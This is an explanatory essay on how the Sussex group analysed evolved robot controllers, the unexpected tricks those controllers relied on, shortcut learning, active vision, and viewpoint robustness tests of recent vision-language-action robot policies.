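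In a 1992 paper, the Sussex group suggested that an evolved network might not need to be analysed if its behaviour was good enough. But in December of that year, the group's *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers* (Cliff, Husbands and Harvey, 1992) called analysis an essential step away from treating such networks as "magical black boxes".

### How the group took a network apart

The researchers borrowed their approach from neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce animals' behaviour. They could not simply solve the equations for a whole network, because each unit's response has sharp corners and noise enters at many points.

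The researchers first drew every unit and link that the genotype specified, then crossed out any that could not affect the robot's behaviour, such as a unit with no outgoing links. Many of these had probably been useful in earlier generations. When they wanted to explain how the robot steered by sight, they also set aside the parts that only handled collisions. Next they ran the robot, recorded every sensor reading, unit output and wheel speed, and crossed out the units that stayed inactive. Before accepting a deletion, they checked that the robot performed as well without that part.

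What remained was often still hard to follow because noise blurred the recordings. The researchers therefore switched off the network's internal noise, which biologists cannot do with an animal, and ran the robot again. They could then see which units' activity rose and fell together. They also redrew the network without its original labels of "input", "hidden" and "output", because the evolved units often had other functions.

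The researchers had to analyse feedback loops separately, because a loop can keep a unit active even when no sensor is active. They calculated which loops would settle at a steady level and what that level would be. They then related the network's activity to what the robot would see from each position. Cliff and colleagues describe this stage as treating the robot and its surroundings as one coupled system, in which each movement changes the next sensor reading.

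### Two robots that found the centre of a room

The first networks to get this full treatment controlled the group's early simulated robots, which had two photoreceptors and six touch sensors. The floor and ceiling of their round, black-walled room were white. A robot's score was the sum, over the whole trial, of

e^(−s × r²),

where r was its distance from the centre and s a constant. A robot near the wall earned almost nothing. The researchers evolved eight populations of 60 for 100 generations, and about half of the populations barely improved on their random ancestors. The best controllers from the two most successful populations, which they called C1 and C2, both took the robot from the wall to the centre and kept it there.

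Two oddities were visible in the robot's behaviour. C1 held its position by spinning on the spot, which didn't lower its fitness because the fitness function didn't include energy use. C2 drove the robot backwards and finished in a tight circle. Otherwise the two behaved very similarly, although their networks had little in common.

In C1, the photoreceptors pointed 6 degrees to either side of straight ahead. The key part was unit 2, which was originally the input for the front-right whisker. C1 avoided the walls by sight, so it made little use of the whisker, and evolution had turned unit 2 into a light-operated switch.

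At the start of a run, a fairly bright view activated unit 2, which vetoed unit 12, and the robot made a tight turn. The turn brought the dark wall into view, so unit 2 switched off and unit 12 briefly switched on. This turned the robot away from the wall, the view brightened, and unit 2 vetoed unit 12 again. But unit 12 had already activated unit 13, which stayed active through a link to itself. With unit 13 active, the robot followed a wide curve towards the centre. There the black walls filled more of its view, unit 2 switched off again, and unit 12 set the robot spinning.

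The spin also drifted slightly, because one of the units driving it occasionally cut out. Brightness hardly varied in the area around the centre, so without this drift a robot could have spun forever at the edge of that area. The drift made it more likely to cross the exact centre, where it scored most.

C2's photoreceptors pointed 60 degrees to either side, but analysis showed that it used only the right one. When that receptor's reading was high enough, unit 1 vetoed unit 15 and the robot turned tightly. Away from the centre, the turn soon lowered the reading and the robot went straight again. Near the centre, turning hardly changed the reading, so the robot kept circling. It crossed the room in a straight line broken by short bursts of turning.

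### When the analysis was wrong

After tracing both networks, the researchers concluded that C1 and C2 each recognised the centre by a particular level of light. That level depends on the height of the walls relative to the width of the room, and the walls had always been 15 units high in a room with a radius of 20. Cliff and colleagues therefore stated in 1992 that both controllers depended on this ratio. To get more general controllers, the group evolved another eight populations and varied the wall height randomly between 5 and 40 units from trial to trial.

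*General visual robot controller networks via artificial evolution* (Cliff, Harvey and Husbands, 1993) reports that the new controllers, which had evolved with varying wall heights, did about equally well at every height, though not quite as well as C1 and C2 had done in their original room. The researchers also tested C1 and C2 across the whole range. C1 deteriorated rapidly once the walls were lower than 15, while C2 worked well at every height and did better than the new controllers.

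The researchers admitted that they had reached their earlier conclusion "mistakenly". Their description of C2's wiring may well have been right, but they had misjudged how the wiring would interact with a changed room. A behavioural test exposed the error without requiring any knowledge of the network. It also distinguished between two controllers that had looked almost equally good. C1, the fragile one, had scored higher in the original room.

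The researchers then explained the surprise by mapping the brightness each photoreceptor would detect at every distance from the centre and viewing angle, for a given wall height. They laid the two photoreceptors' maps over each other, marked the regions where the pair of readings stayed the same, and calculated from C2's feedback loops which way the robot would most probably move in each region. At every wall height, they found at least one point near the centre of the room that attracted the robot from its surroundings. The paths they recorded with walls of height 5 agreed closely with the prediction.

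Cliff and colleagues credited C2's generality to strong selection for robustness, since the robots and networks were noisy and only the worst of eight trials counted. But C1 evolved under the same selection and did not become general, so selection for robustness cannot be the whole explanation.

The case also shows a weakness in excluding idle parts from an analysis, since a part that is idle in the recorded runs may be active under other conditions. The first analysis dropped C2's left photoreceptor because its unit never received enough input in those runs to send a veto. Lower walls would have let more white into view, which might have pushed the unit past its threshold. The researchers do not say whether this happened, but their later map used the readings of both photoreceptors.

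### Noise that did useful work

Other tricks would have been much harder to identify from behaviour alone. In *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control*, Husbands, Harvey and Cliff (1993) examined robots that had touch sensors but no vision and had evolved to stay away from the walls of a round room. An early controller drove its robot in a wide circle even when nothing touched a sensor. The network's own noise produced the signal behind this movement.

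Husbands and colleagues found units that they called generators in nearly all of the successful networks they studied. A generator sends its output back to itself along three links. Each unit in these networks halves whatever it receives, up to a maximum output of 1. With only two links back to itself, a unit at full output would receive 2, and noise of −0.1 could reduce this to 1.9, lowering its output to 0.95. With three links it receives at least 2.9, so its output stays at 1. Three links also make a small signal grow by about half at every step. Noise is enough to start this growth, because a unit's output can rise above zero but never fall below it.

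By about the seventieth generation, the best controller used noise more subtly. Its left wheel ran steadily at half speed. The right wheel took its speed from unit 12, which received signals of 1.0, about 0.25 and about 0.1, and halved their sum to about 0.67. The robot's software happened to place the boundary between half speed and full speed at 0.67. Noise moved the unit's output between about 0.55 and 0.79, so the right wheel kept switching between the two speeds and the robot alternated between straight lines and curves. The resulting path was wider and scored better than the plain circle.

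An observer would have seen the alternation but could not have told whether it came from noise, a regular oscillator or some reaction to the room. Switching off the noise would have settled this, but that means intervening in the network, and somebody would have had to suspect the noise first. C1, by contrast, worked nearly as well without internal noise, and could still reach the centre with eight times the noise under which it had evolved.

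### The controller that followed a cylinder

The gantry controller that followed a moving white cylinder relied on an even less likely source of noise. It came from the narrow-target stage of 1994, and Harvey and colleagues analysed it to find out why it followed the cylinder so smoothly. Its visual rules used the brightness of receptive field 1, v1, and that of field 2, v2:

| v1 | v2 | Movement |
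|---|---|---|
| low | low | turns on the spot |
| low | medium high | moves in a circle of medium radius |
| low | very high | turns on the spot, because unit 1 vetoes itself |
| high | any level | goes straight ahead |

The third field had no effect. When field 1 was bright, vetoes between the motor units kept the robot going straight. The medium circle accounts for the smooth tracking.

When both fields were dark, an unexpected circuit turned the robot to search for its target. The software error that had disabled the touch sensors had also made unit 5, one of the four touch inputs, produce random values between 0 and 0.25 instead of staying silent. The evolved controller fed this noise into two linked feedback loops, which produced the turn.

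The fault probably helped because its output was never negative. Unit 5 therefore always pushed the loops in the same direction, unlike the network's ordinary noise, which averaged zero. The later shape controller also had unit 5 in its turning circuit, but Harvey and colleagues do not say whether they had corrected the error by then.

Watching the robot would not have revealed the role of unit 5, because the robot turned when it saw nothing bright, as any searching robot would. But an engineer who repaired the touch sensors would have removed the noise and might have stopped the robot from searching. Nobody reports trying this with the tracking controller.

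Behaviour alone exposed a trick in some of the controllers other than the tracker. These also found the narrow target under the conditions in which they had evolved, but when the researchers started them from other positions or tested them with the moving cylinder, they tended to chase spots of light reflected on the walls. During evolution, the target had stayed in one place and the robot had always started from the same corner, so a reflection in a fixed position could have guided it about as well as the target did.

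The researchers discovered the reflections by accident, while testing whether a controller that could find a stationary target could also follow a moving one. A varied enough test can in this way reveal tricks that nobody has thought of.

The tracker passed these tests, but according to the analysis, the position of field 2 also let it use visual features of the arena other than the target to fix on the target quickly. It coped with new positions and other targets, so it evidently did not need those features, and the tests did not reveal that it used them.

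### Sorting the tricks

The table below lists the tricks that the Sussex papers document clearly, including two from the small wheeled Khepera robot. The last column gives the least intrusive method that would have exposed each one.

| Trick | How it came to light | What would have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| C1 spins to stay at the centre | watching | watching |
| C2 drives backwards | watching | watching |
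| Some narrow-target controllers steer by reflections | new starting places and a moving target | the same test |
| Early gantry controllers rely on the light of one time of day | the change from day to night | the same test |
| A Khepera controller relies on turning exactly 90 degrees | transfer to the real robot | the same test |
| Another Khepera controller relies on heavy sensor noise | transfer to the real robot | the same test |
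| C1 relies on the height of the walls | changing the walls | the same test |
| Controllers that time a bright period rely on the robot's speed | changing the speed, after analysis | changing the speed |
| C2 uses only one photoreceptor | analysis | covering each photoreceptor in turn |
| The tracker uses features of the arena besides the target | analysis | changing the walls around the target |
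| The 1994 shape controller compares brightness at two points | analysis | showing it other shapes |
| The open-loop controller stops using the camera | analysis | removing the triangle once the robot sets off |
| C1 uses a whisker's unit as a light switch | analysis | analysis |
| A touch-only robot uses noise to vary a wheel's speed | analysis | analysis |
| The tracker uses a faulty touch sensor to turn | analysis | analysis |
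| The open-loop controller uses gas to time its curve | analysis | analysis |

Analysis exposed eight of the sixteen tricks in the table, but a behavioural test could have exposed four of those eight. Only the other four, a quarter of the list, needed analysis. Some entries are debatable, and dividing up the mechanisms differently would change these numbers.

All four tricks in that quarter concern which parts inside the controller produce a movement, whereas most of the others concern what the controller depends on in its body or surroundings. If a controller depends on a reflection, a wall or a certain speed, changing that thing visibly changes what the robot does. But two different mechanisms inside a network can produce the same movements, as in the matched pair of timing controllers that Smith and colleagues studied, one with gas and one without.

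A test would also have revealed less than analysis in several of the middle cases. If the 1994 shape controller had ignored an upside-down triangle, the researchers would have learned that it did not recognise triangles in general. They would still have had to work out, perhaps by trying many more shapes, that it needed one bright point and one dark one, which analysis showed them directly.

### Thinking of the right test

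A behavioural test can reveal a trick only if somebody thinks to run it. The researchers got the idea of changing the height of the walls from their analysis of C1 and C2, even though that analysis was wrong about C2. They also tested the robot's speed after an analysis had shown that two controllers worked by timing. They discovered the dependence on daylight because night fell, and could easily have missed it if they had always worked at the same hours.

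C1's whisker is the clearest example. It was still connected to unit 2 in the final network, so pressing it while the robot was spinning at the centre would presumably have made unit 2 veto unit 12 and interrupt the spin. That behavioural test could have hinted at this trick too, but nobody would have had a reason to press one whisker on a robot that steered by sight unless they had already seen the network.

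Finding machine time for tests was a smaller obstacle than thinking of which features to vary. Testing five versions of each of six features, such as the target's shape and the robot's starting place, in every combination would have required 15,625 trials. At 25 seconds each, they would have taken about four and a half days on the gantry, not counting the time to reset the arena. These trials would have found a dependence on any of the six features, but could have missed a dependence on a feature that nobody had listed.

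Analysis can suggest tests that might otherwise be missed. Without the equations of the open-loop controller, a tester would have had little reason to light one small part of its view for a fraction of a second. The wall-height experiment shows why the tests are still worth running after the analysis.

### Small enough to trace

The researchers could analyse these networks because little of each one mattered. The active part of the shape controller had ten units, and the whole open-loop network had eight. Smith and colleagues changed single numbers in the genotypes of other successful controllers and found that roughly 80 percent of the changes made no difference to the score.

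Having few visual inputs helped the analysis as much as having few units. C2's two photoreceptors each had 17 brightness levels, which gives 289 possible pairs of readings, so the researchers could draw all the pairs that occurred in a room on one map. The controller that Jakobi tested under the flashing lamps used eight pixels with 16 levels each, which gives about 4.3 billion possible combinations.

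Loops make a network even harder to analyse, because its response then depends on its earlier activity as well as its present readings. Smith and colleagues could not give a full quantitative description of even the three-unit timer in the gas-free controller of the matched pair, and could describe its drift only in general terms.

The larger networks received less analysis. Jakobi did not trace how his 47-unit controller worked. If it relied on a trick like the tracker's use of a faulty touch sensor, his 200 trials on the real robot would not have shown it.

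## Is a two-input strategy a shortcut or a sound way to see?

One interpretation of the evolved controllers is that the robots never perceived a shape and passed their test by a trick using brightness at two spots. The opposite interpretation is that they did what the researchers asked, with very little equipment, by moving so that the task became easy. People on both sides agree on how the mechanism works but disagree about what the task was and how far conditions should be able to change before the robot fails.

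### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. The paper mainly covers large networks that learn from examples, but it includes evolutionary algorithms among the methods that can produce shortcuts.

They illustrate the idea with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. It did no better than guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned where each object appeared and not what it looked like. A rule based on shape would have scored just as well on the original pictures, and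 so would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller, so the score alone was not enough to tell which rule the network used.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by how widely they work. Some rules fail even on the training examples, and others work only on those. Shortcuts also work on new examples of the same kind, but only the intended solution works on examples that differ systematically from the training set. They add that what counts as the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

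For the robots, then, a shortcut is a decision rule that scores well under the conditions of selection but fails when incidental conditions change while the intended task stays the same. The number of inputs a rule uses does not determine whether it is a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues point out that ignoring evidence can even help, since a system that recognises objects should give the same answer wherever the object appears in the picture.

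### Score, intention and generalisation

There are three separate questions about a controller: whether it satisfied the fitness function, whether it did what the researchers meant, and whether it would generalise. The answers differ for the 1994 shape controller.

The two-input strategy clearly satisfied the fitness function, E3. But the triangle seems to have hung in the same place throughout the run, so its position and shape always coincided, as they did for the stars and moons. The analysis shows that the evolved controller didn't rely on position alone, but without a trial that swapped the shapes, nobody knows how much the fixed arrangement helped.

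Harvey and colleagues wanted the robot to approach the triangle and ignore the rectangle, and hoped this would demonstrate the value of evolving the visual morphology together with the network. They did not say that the robot should recognise triangles in general. When Jakobi returned to the task in 1997, he counted a controller as successful if it reliably performed its evolved task in reality, whatever its method. By that standard, the 1994 controller usually did what the researchers intended.

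The controllers differ most in how well they generalise. The table covers changes to the conditions under which each controller evolved or normally ran, and the last column lists only changes relevant to whether it used a shortcut.

| Controller | Still worked after | Failed after | No reported test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best narrow-target controller, 1994 | new starting places; smaller, moved and differently shaped targets; a moving cylinder | none reported | different walls around the target |
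| Other narrow-target controllers, 1994 | none reported | new starting places; a moving cylinder | different target shapes |
| Shape controller, 1994 | other starting places near the far wall | opened blinds; flashing lamps | swapped shapes; upside-down triangle; third shapes; other sizes |
| Jakobi's controller, 1997 | transfer to the real robot under flashing lamps | none reported | upside-down triangle; third shapes; other sizes |
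| Open-loop GasNet | transfer to the real robot under flashing lamps | none reported | upside-down triangle; third shapes; other sizes |
| Two controllers that timed a bright period | none reported | double and quarter speed | upside-down triangle; third shapes; other sizes |

The narrow-target controllers that chased reflections used the clearest shortcuts, since their task stayed the same and only incidental conditions changed. Harvey and colleagues concluded that researchers who want robust and general behaviour must set up tasks and environments very carefully. They were also encouraged that several other controllers were far more general than the fitness function had led them to expect.

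The 1994 shape controller also used a shortcut, at least for lighting. Opening a blind changes the light but not the triangle, and the researchers wanted the robot to keep finding it. But the controller wasn't fragile because it compared two points, since later controllers did the same and still worked under the flashing lamps.

Part of the difference may have been the brightness threshold. The veto links of 1994 probably switched at a level that a dark wall could exceed under the lamps, while the open-loop GasNet had a higher threshold that excluded nearly all wall readings. Whether this kind of rule was a shortcut could therefore depend on the threshold that evolved.

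The two timing controllers are harder to classify. Doubling the motor speed seems like an incidental change because it doesn't alter the shapes. But one could equally say that the researchers gave the controller a different body, since no controller that measures width by timing can work at an unknown speed unless it also senses how fast it is turning.

### The missing test of size

An upside-down triangle may not be the fairest test for these robots, though it is the obvious one. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a good test of generalisation should differ clearly from the training conditions, have a well-defined intended solution and be hard for current systems. Turning the triangle over is a clear change, but what the robot should do in response is less clear. It should approach if the goal was to detect triangles, but not necessarily if the goal was only to tell two particular pieces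 of paper apart.

Making both shapes smaller avoids this problem, since the robot should still go to the triangle. A calculation suggests that some controllers would fail this test. From 80 centimetres away, the two invented visual inputs that illustrated the second Sussex strategy meet the wall 5 and 17 centimetres above the floor. If Jakobi's shapes were halved in size and stood on the floor, each would be 10 centimetres wide and 11.25 high, so the upper input would pass over both.

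The upper input now passes over the top of both shapes and stays dark. The lower one still crosses white paper on each. At a height of 5 centimetres, the small triangle is

10 × (1 − 5 / 11.25) ≈ 5.6 centimetres wide,

while the rectangle is 10 centimetres wide. A robot that drives forward when the lower input is bright and the upper one dark would set off towards whichever shape it met first. A robot that waits until the lower input has been bright alone for some minimum time would be more likely to choose the rectangle, because the lower input stays on the rectangle for longer.

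A controller that failed in this way would be using a shortcut even on a narrow view of the task, because its rule would work only while both shapes were tall enough to reach the upper input. Jakobi's simulation never changed the height of the shapes, so selection did not favour controllers that could handle such changes, although the extra pixels in his own controller might have helped.

### Seeing by moving

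The favourable reading of a two-input strategy draws on the idea of active vision. *Evolutionary Active Vision Toward Three Dimensional Landmark-Navigation* (Suzuki and Floreano, 2006) describes an active vision system as one that picks out the image properties its task requires and ignores the rest. Such a system has no clear need for the detailed internal reconstruction of the scene that much of computer vision aimed at. It can also move to get a more useful view, as the Sussex robots did when they turned.

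The Sussex researchers thought that many animals see like this. Cliff and Noble describe real flies as "a collection of neat tricks" that exploit regularities in their surroundings. They argue that a fly's body shape, eye optics and flight aerodynamics all help it chase another of its species, and that it is hard to point to any stored knowledge about flies. The tricks sometimes fail, and flies also chase other species, distant birds and peas that biologists throw near them.

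Chasing a pea would reveal a shortcut if an engineer had designed the fly to detect other flies. But natural selection has no intended solution, only effects on survival and reproduction, and chasing an occasional pea presumably does the fly little harm. The robots fall in between, because their rules evolved but researchers chose the task.

Other insects also appear to use movement to match simple cues. Floreano and his colleagues cite experiments in which fruit flies distinguished a triangle from a T by moving so that the figure fell on cells sensitive to the height of a horizontal edge. The Sussex robots did something similar with a sloping edge, although they are not models of a fly's nervous system.

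A simple cue can also be very general, as Cliff and Noble's example of the gannet shows. This seabird dives for fish and can hit the water at 24 metres a second. It has to fold its wings just before impact, because folding late would break them and folding early would leave it unable to steer after the fish. The open-loop controller is similarly unable to steer after its switch.

The psychologist David Lee argued that the gannet could time this from the way the image of the water expands. Suppose that a point on the surface lies a distance X to one side of where the bird is heading, and that the bird is Z away from the water and approaching at speed v. In the image, the point's distance from the centre of expansion is roughly

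X / Z,

and that distance grows at a rate of

X × v / Z².

Dividing the distance by its rate of growth gives Z / v, which is the time until impact if the speed stays constant. Cliff and Noble state this ratio inverted. A bird 10 metres above the water and falling at 20 metres a second would calculate 0.5 seconds, but because gravity speeds it up, it would hit the water in about 0.45 seconds. The bird doesn't need to know its height or speed, and the calculation works for any visible point on the surface.

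A rule can use very little of the image without being a shortcut. The gannet's ratio holds in almost every dive because it follows from the geometry of approaching any surface. The robot's rule, which compares two points, has a much smaller range because it relies on the geometry of one particular pair of shapes.

### Does moving make a hard discrimination easy?

The Sussex experiments did not compare the moving robot with one that had to classify the shapes without moving. Kato and Floreano made this comparison with an artificial eye that moved over pictures on a computer. Each picture was 320 by 240 pixels and showed one black triangle or square, between 20 and 100 pixels high, in a random place on a white background. They made the base of every triangle twice its height, so that a triangle and a square of the same height had the same area, which removed area as a possible shortcut.

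The eye had nine visual inputs in a three-by-three grid and could zoom. Its network had 96 links, which ran directly from inputs to outputs or between outputs. Two outputs classified the picture as a triangle or a square, and the other four moved and adjusted the eye. The system took 50 steps on each picture and classified it at every step. Its fitness was the proportion of correct classifications over 20 pictures, so a system that always chose the same shape would score 0.5.

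Kato and Floreano evolved 100 networks at a time for 150 generations, in five runs. The best networks could not score 1 because they had to start answering before they had found the shape, but by the last step they classified every shape correctly, whatever its size and position. They moved the eye onto the shape and slid it up and down one side. If the edge was vertical they answered "square", and otherwise "triangle". Some checked a corner instead.

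For comparison, Floreano's group trained stationary networks that received the whole picture at once, divided into 192 blocks of 20 by 20 pixels. They used backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts a network's links to reduce its errors. The largest network had 15 units between inputs and outputs, and about 2,900 links. Each training session used 300,000 pictures, as many as an evolutionary run, but none of the networks did better than chance.

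That difference is striking, but the two systems differed in more than movement. They were trained differently, and the moving eye had 50 looks at each picture while the stationary network had one. The smallest shapes were no larger than a single block, so averaging over the block could blur them badly, although using one pixel from each block gave the same result. Floreano and his colleagues accepted that another kind of stationary network might succeed. A convolutional network would have been an obvious candidate, because it applies the same small filters all over an image and so does not have to learn to detect edges separately at each position.

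The experiment shows that movement can make the task solvable for a very simple network. The network responded to an edge only when it fell on particular inputs, so without eye movement it could not have recognised shapes of every size in every position. Moving the eye brought the edge to the right inputs. This resolves some of the doubts about the Sussex robots, which saw shapes that varied less in apparent size. But the rule still depended on a single feature, so a figure with a flat top and sloping sides would probably have counted as a triangle.

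The feature also changed with the task. Floreano's group later evolved the system to separate convex from concave rectangular figures, and all of the best networks came to rely on corners.

### Two squares that never fit in one view

Suzuki and Floreano designed a task that a robot could not reliably solve with a single glance. A simulated robot with a movable camera drove in an arena 6 metres long and 2 wide. Two facing walls each carried two black squares, one higher than the other. The walls differed only in the relative position of their squares, and the camera could not see both squares on a wall at once. To be sure of reaching the correct end, the robot had to look at one square, then the other, and keep some information about the first. It earned the reward for arriving only if it had already detected a lower and an upper square, which stopped robots from succeeding without looking.

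The best evolved robot reached the goal in all six trials. It turned until it found a lower square, then pointed the camera up and to the right. If an upper square appeared soon afterwards, the robot drove to the goal. If not, it resumed searching. Once it had set off, seeing another lower square had no effect. This behaviour is a limited form of the open-loop control found in the GasNet.

Like the second Sussex strategy, this rule converted a spatial relation into a delay, and it had a similar weakness. When Suzuki and Floreano moved the upper squares more than 20 centimetres towards the centre, the robot could no longer tell the walls apart. This failure marks the limit of what the robot had evolved to detect, but it does not prove that the rule was a shortcut, because the shift presumably also made the walls more alike.

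The robot's ability to sense its own movement was important in Suzuki and Floreano's experiment. When they repeated the evolution without the two inputs that reported the camera's angle, the best robots in all six runs went the same way whichever wall they faced, so they reached the goal in at most three of six trials. The Sussex controllers had no such inputs, which helps to explain why those that relied on timing depended on one turning speed.

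The authors speculated that insects might also store a sequence of events like this, because it would need less memory than storing whole images. But they acknowledged evidence that insects may store images and match them to what they see. The robot's minimal solution does not settle which method insects use.

### Would perceiving a triangle require a representation?

People who claim that the robots never perceived shape often also assume that a system which really perceived a triangle would contain some representation of it. Cliff and Noble found this assumption difficult to test because nobody had an operational definition of representation, by which they meant a procedure that an independent person could use to establish whether a given system used representations.

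Their view that a representation must stand for something to somebody came from Harvey, who held that representing involves four things: P is used by Q to represent R to S. Inside a controller, P might be the activity of a unit and R the edge of a shape, but it is hard to find a Q or an S. Treating one part of the network as a reader of another part's activity divides the controller into smaller agents that exchange messages, and somebody then has to explain how each agent understands them. If each agent does so through a still smaller reader inside it, the explanation never ends.

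Cliff and Noble support this with an example from the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Lynn Stein, in which a wire carries a positive voltage whenever something red is in view. An observer can reasonably say that the voltage represents red. Brooks and Stein argue that, for the robot, the voltage is the presence of red, because the robot has no other access to the colour to compare the voltage with.

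Cliff and Noble preferred to treat "knowledge" and "representation" as placeholders for mechanisms that researchers had not yet identified. Once an analysis was complete, they thought, the words would add nothing to the explanation. They expected this to hold for complicated tasks as well as simple ones. But they also conceded that, without an agreed operational definition, arguments for or against representations playing a part in evolved vision are unsound. This weakens their earlier claim that the evolved robots used none.

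It also weakens the critical reading of the robots. A critic cannot show that the robot failed to perceive a triangle just by pointing out that its network stores nothing like one. The critic must first say what perceiving requires and how to check for it. We can ask whether the robot uses a shortcut without defining perception, because that question concerns only which changes make the robot fail.

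Geirhos and colleagues recommend not attributing a high-level ability to a machine-learning system when shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. They describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtly different colours, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. This caution is easy to apply to the shape controllers, since a comparison of two points explains everything the researchers saw them do with the shapes, but it doesn't imply that the comparison was a failure.

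### Was the arena too simple?

Martin (2001) raises a broader objection in *The Simulated Evolution of Robot Perception*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. Martin writes that earlier evolutionary work with video had reduced the image to either three or sixteen pixels, which limited the work to "carefully constructed worlds". The Sussex genotype of 1994 also had three receptive fields. A minimal solution is unsurprising when researchers allow only three inputs and provide white shapes on dark walls.

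The Sussex group had an answer to the objection about inputs, since the successful controllers still used very few after the limit of three was removed. But those populations started from small networks, and the arena was no richer in visual cues than before. The randomised lighting made the task harder by removing cues, which left even less for additional inputs to detect.

Martin's own work suggests that evolution can need help in less tidy surroundings. He collected video from a robot in the corridors of two buildings and evolved programs to find the lowest point that was not floor in each of six columns of every image. In one corridor, the brightness of the carpet varied from 0 to at least 140 on a scale of 255, partly because some lights had burned out, and the robot cast its own shadow. In the first set of experiments, a population of 10,000 programs evolved for 51 generations and did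 only slightly better than a program that ignored the image. Evolution succeeded only after Martin supplied a rough program as a starting point. The best program evolved from it was off by an average of 2.4 pixels per column, with each error capped at 20 pixels.

After he simplified the form that programs could take, evolution succeeded without this help. Some of the resulting programs combined up to five different measurements of the image in one decision, and used one method at the bottom of the image and another further up. But they persistently mistook a stripe of red carpet, which looked black to the camera, for an obstacle when it was close to the robot, so their more elaborate vision still depended on familiar conditions.

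This supports the view that the simplicity of the Sussex solutions owed much to the arena. But Martin scored his programs on recorded images, against answers he had marked by hand, so they could not move to make their task easier. Floreano's group tested a real robot with a moving camera in a busier place. Its arena was two metres square, with white walls 30 centimetres high, and stood in an office where people came and went while the robot evolved. The camera had 25 visual inputs and could look almost up to the ceiling. The best robots pointed it downwards, where it showed little except the edge between the dark floor and the white wall, and steered away as the white area grew. Looking away from the clutter gave them a simple cue, although it depended on the white walls that the researchers had provided.

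## How far does the case carry over to neural networks trained today?

Robot controllers from 2025 and 2026 share a weakness with many of the gantry controllers. They can succeed in more than 90 percent of their original tests and still depend on where the camera is placed or where an object usually lies. Many learned controllers, which roboticists now usually call policies, are vision-language-action models. These take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot arm.

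Engineers typically start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it on recordings of people steering a robot through each task. They use gradient training, which calculates how a small change to each of the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) would affect the difference between its output and the recorded movement. It then adjusts all the weights together to reduce that difference.

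### Moving the camera

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models on a standard set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, changing one kind of condition at a time. The table gives the success rates of four of the models, in percent.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera viewpoint | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
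| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |

Averaged over all ten models, performance fell by about 62 percentage points with a new viewpoint, 60 with a new starting pose, 30 with new lighting and 23 with a new background. The gantry controllers of 1994 failed when the lighting changed, but new lighting barely affected several of these models.

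A camera on the robot's wrist seems to explain much of this. When the researchers blacked out the fixed camera, leaving only the wrist camera, three of the models still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of trials. Three other models that had only a fixed camera lost 50 to 72 points when the light changed. The wrist camera also helped when the fixed camera moved, as the first two rows of the table show. Like the gantry's camera, it travels with the robot and gets a closer view as the robot approaches its target.

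Fei and colleagues also separated two kinds of change in object layout. Adding distracting objects had little effect on several models, but moving the target sharply reduced success. They concluded that the models had memorised positions. That is plausible, though a policy might instead see the object in its new place but fail to produce a suitable movement.

Their test of the instructions provides stronger evidence. They changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene that contained both, and made similar changes to other tasks. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on these tasks with no instruction. Each scene was paired with only one task in training, so the policy could succeed there without using the words. The 1994 shape controller may have been able to rely on a similar regularity,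 because the triangle seems to have stayed on one side of the rectangle throughout the controller's evolution.

Changes in viewpoint were still a problem in mid-2026. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that lost at most 1.6 points when the light, background or image noise changed, but its success rate fell from 88.6 to 9.8 percent when the camera moved.

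### When the viewpoint gives away the task

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, deliberately created a shortcut on a real robot arm. They put a tissue bag and a snack bag on a table and recorded 20 demonstrations of the arm placing each bag on a plate, always using a camera on the left for the tissue bag and one on the right for the snack bag. They trained π0 on the recordings and then swapped the cameras, so that the instruction for each bag came with the view previously paired with the other.

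People watched the videos and gave each trial a shortcut score of 1 if the arm clearly did the task associated with the viewpoint, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear. The average score was 0.6, and the arm succeeded in 20 percent of trials.

Xing and colleagues then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both viewpoints. The shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose to 75 percent. Separately, they used an image-generating model to show each original demonstration from the other camera's position, which reduced the score to 0.15 and raised success to 55 percent. With ten trials for each of the two swapped combinations, these rates would mean 15 and 11 successes out of 20, up from 4. The improvement is large, but it comes from one small task.

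More varied data removed the reliance here because it varied the right thing. The researchers express this with a measure from information theory. Let u be what matters for the task, such as the object and the instruction, and v something that should not matter, such as the viewpoint. The measure is

2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

H is the entropy, which measures variety in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and eight have 3 bits. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that either u or v provides about the other. The result is 0 if the viewpoint gives no information about the task and 1 if each completely determines the other.

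Suppose a dataset has two equal halves with no tasks or viewpoints in common. With one task and one viewpoint in each half, H(u), H(v) and I are all 1 bit, so the result is 1. With four tasks and four viewpoints in each half, combined freely, both entropies rise to 3 bits and the result falls to one third. But the viewpoint still gives 1 bit of information about the task, because it shows which half a recording came from. A policy could use it to rule out half the tasks. To remove that bit, the halves have to share tasks or viewpoints.

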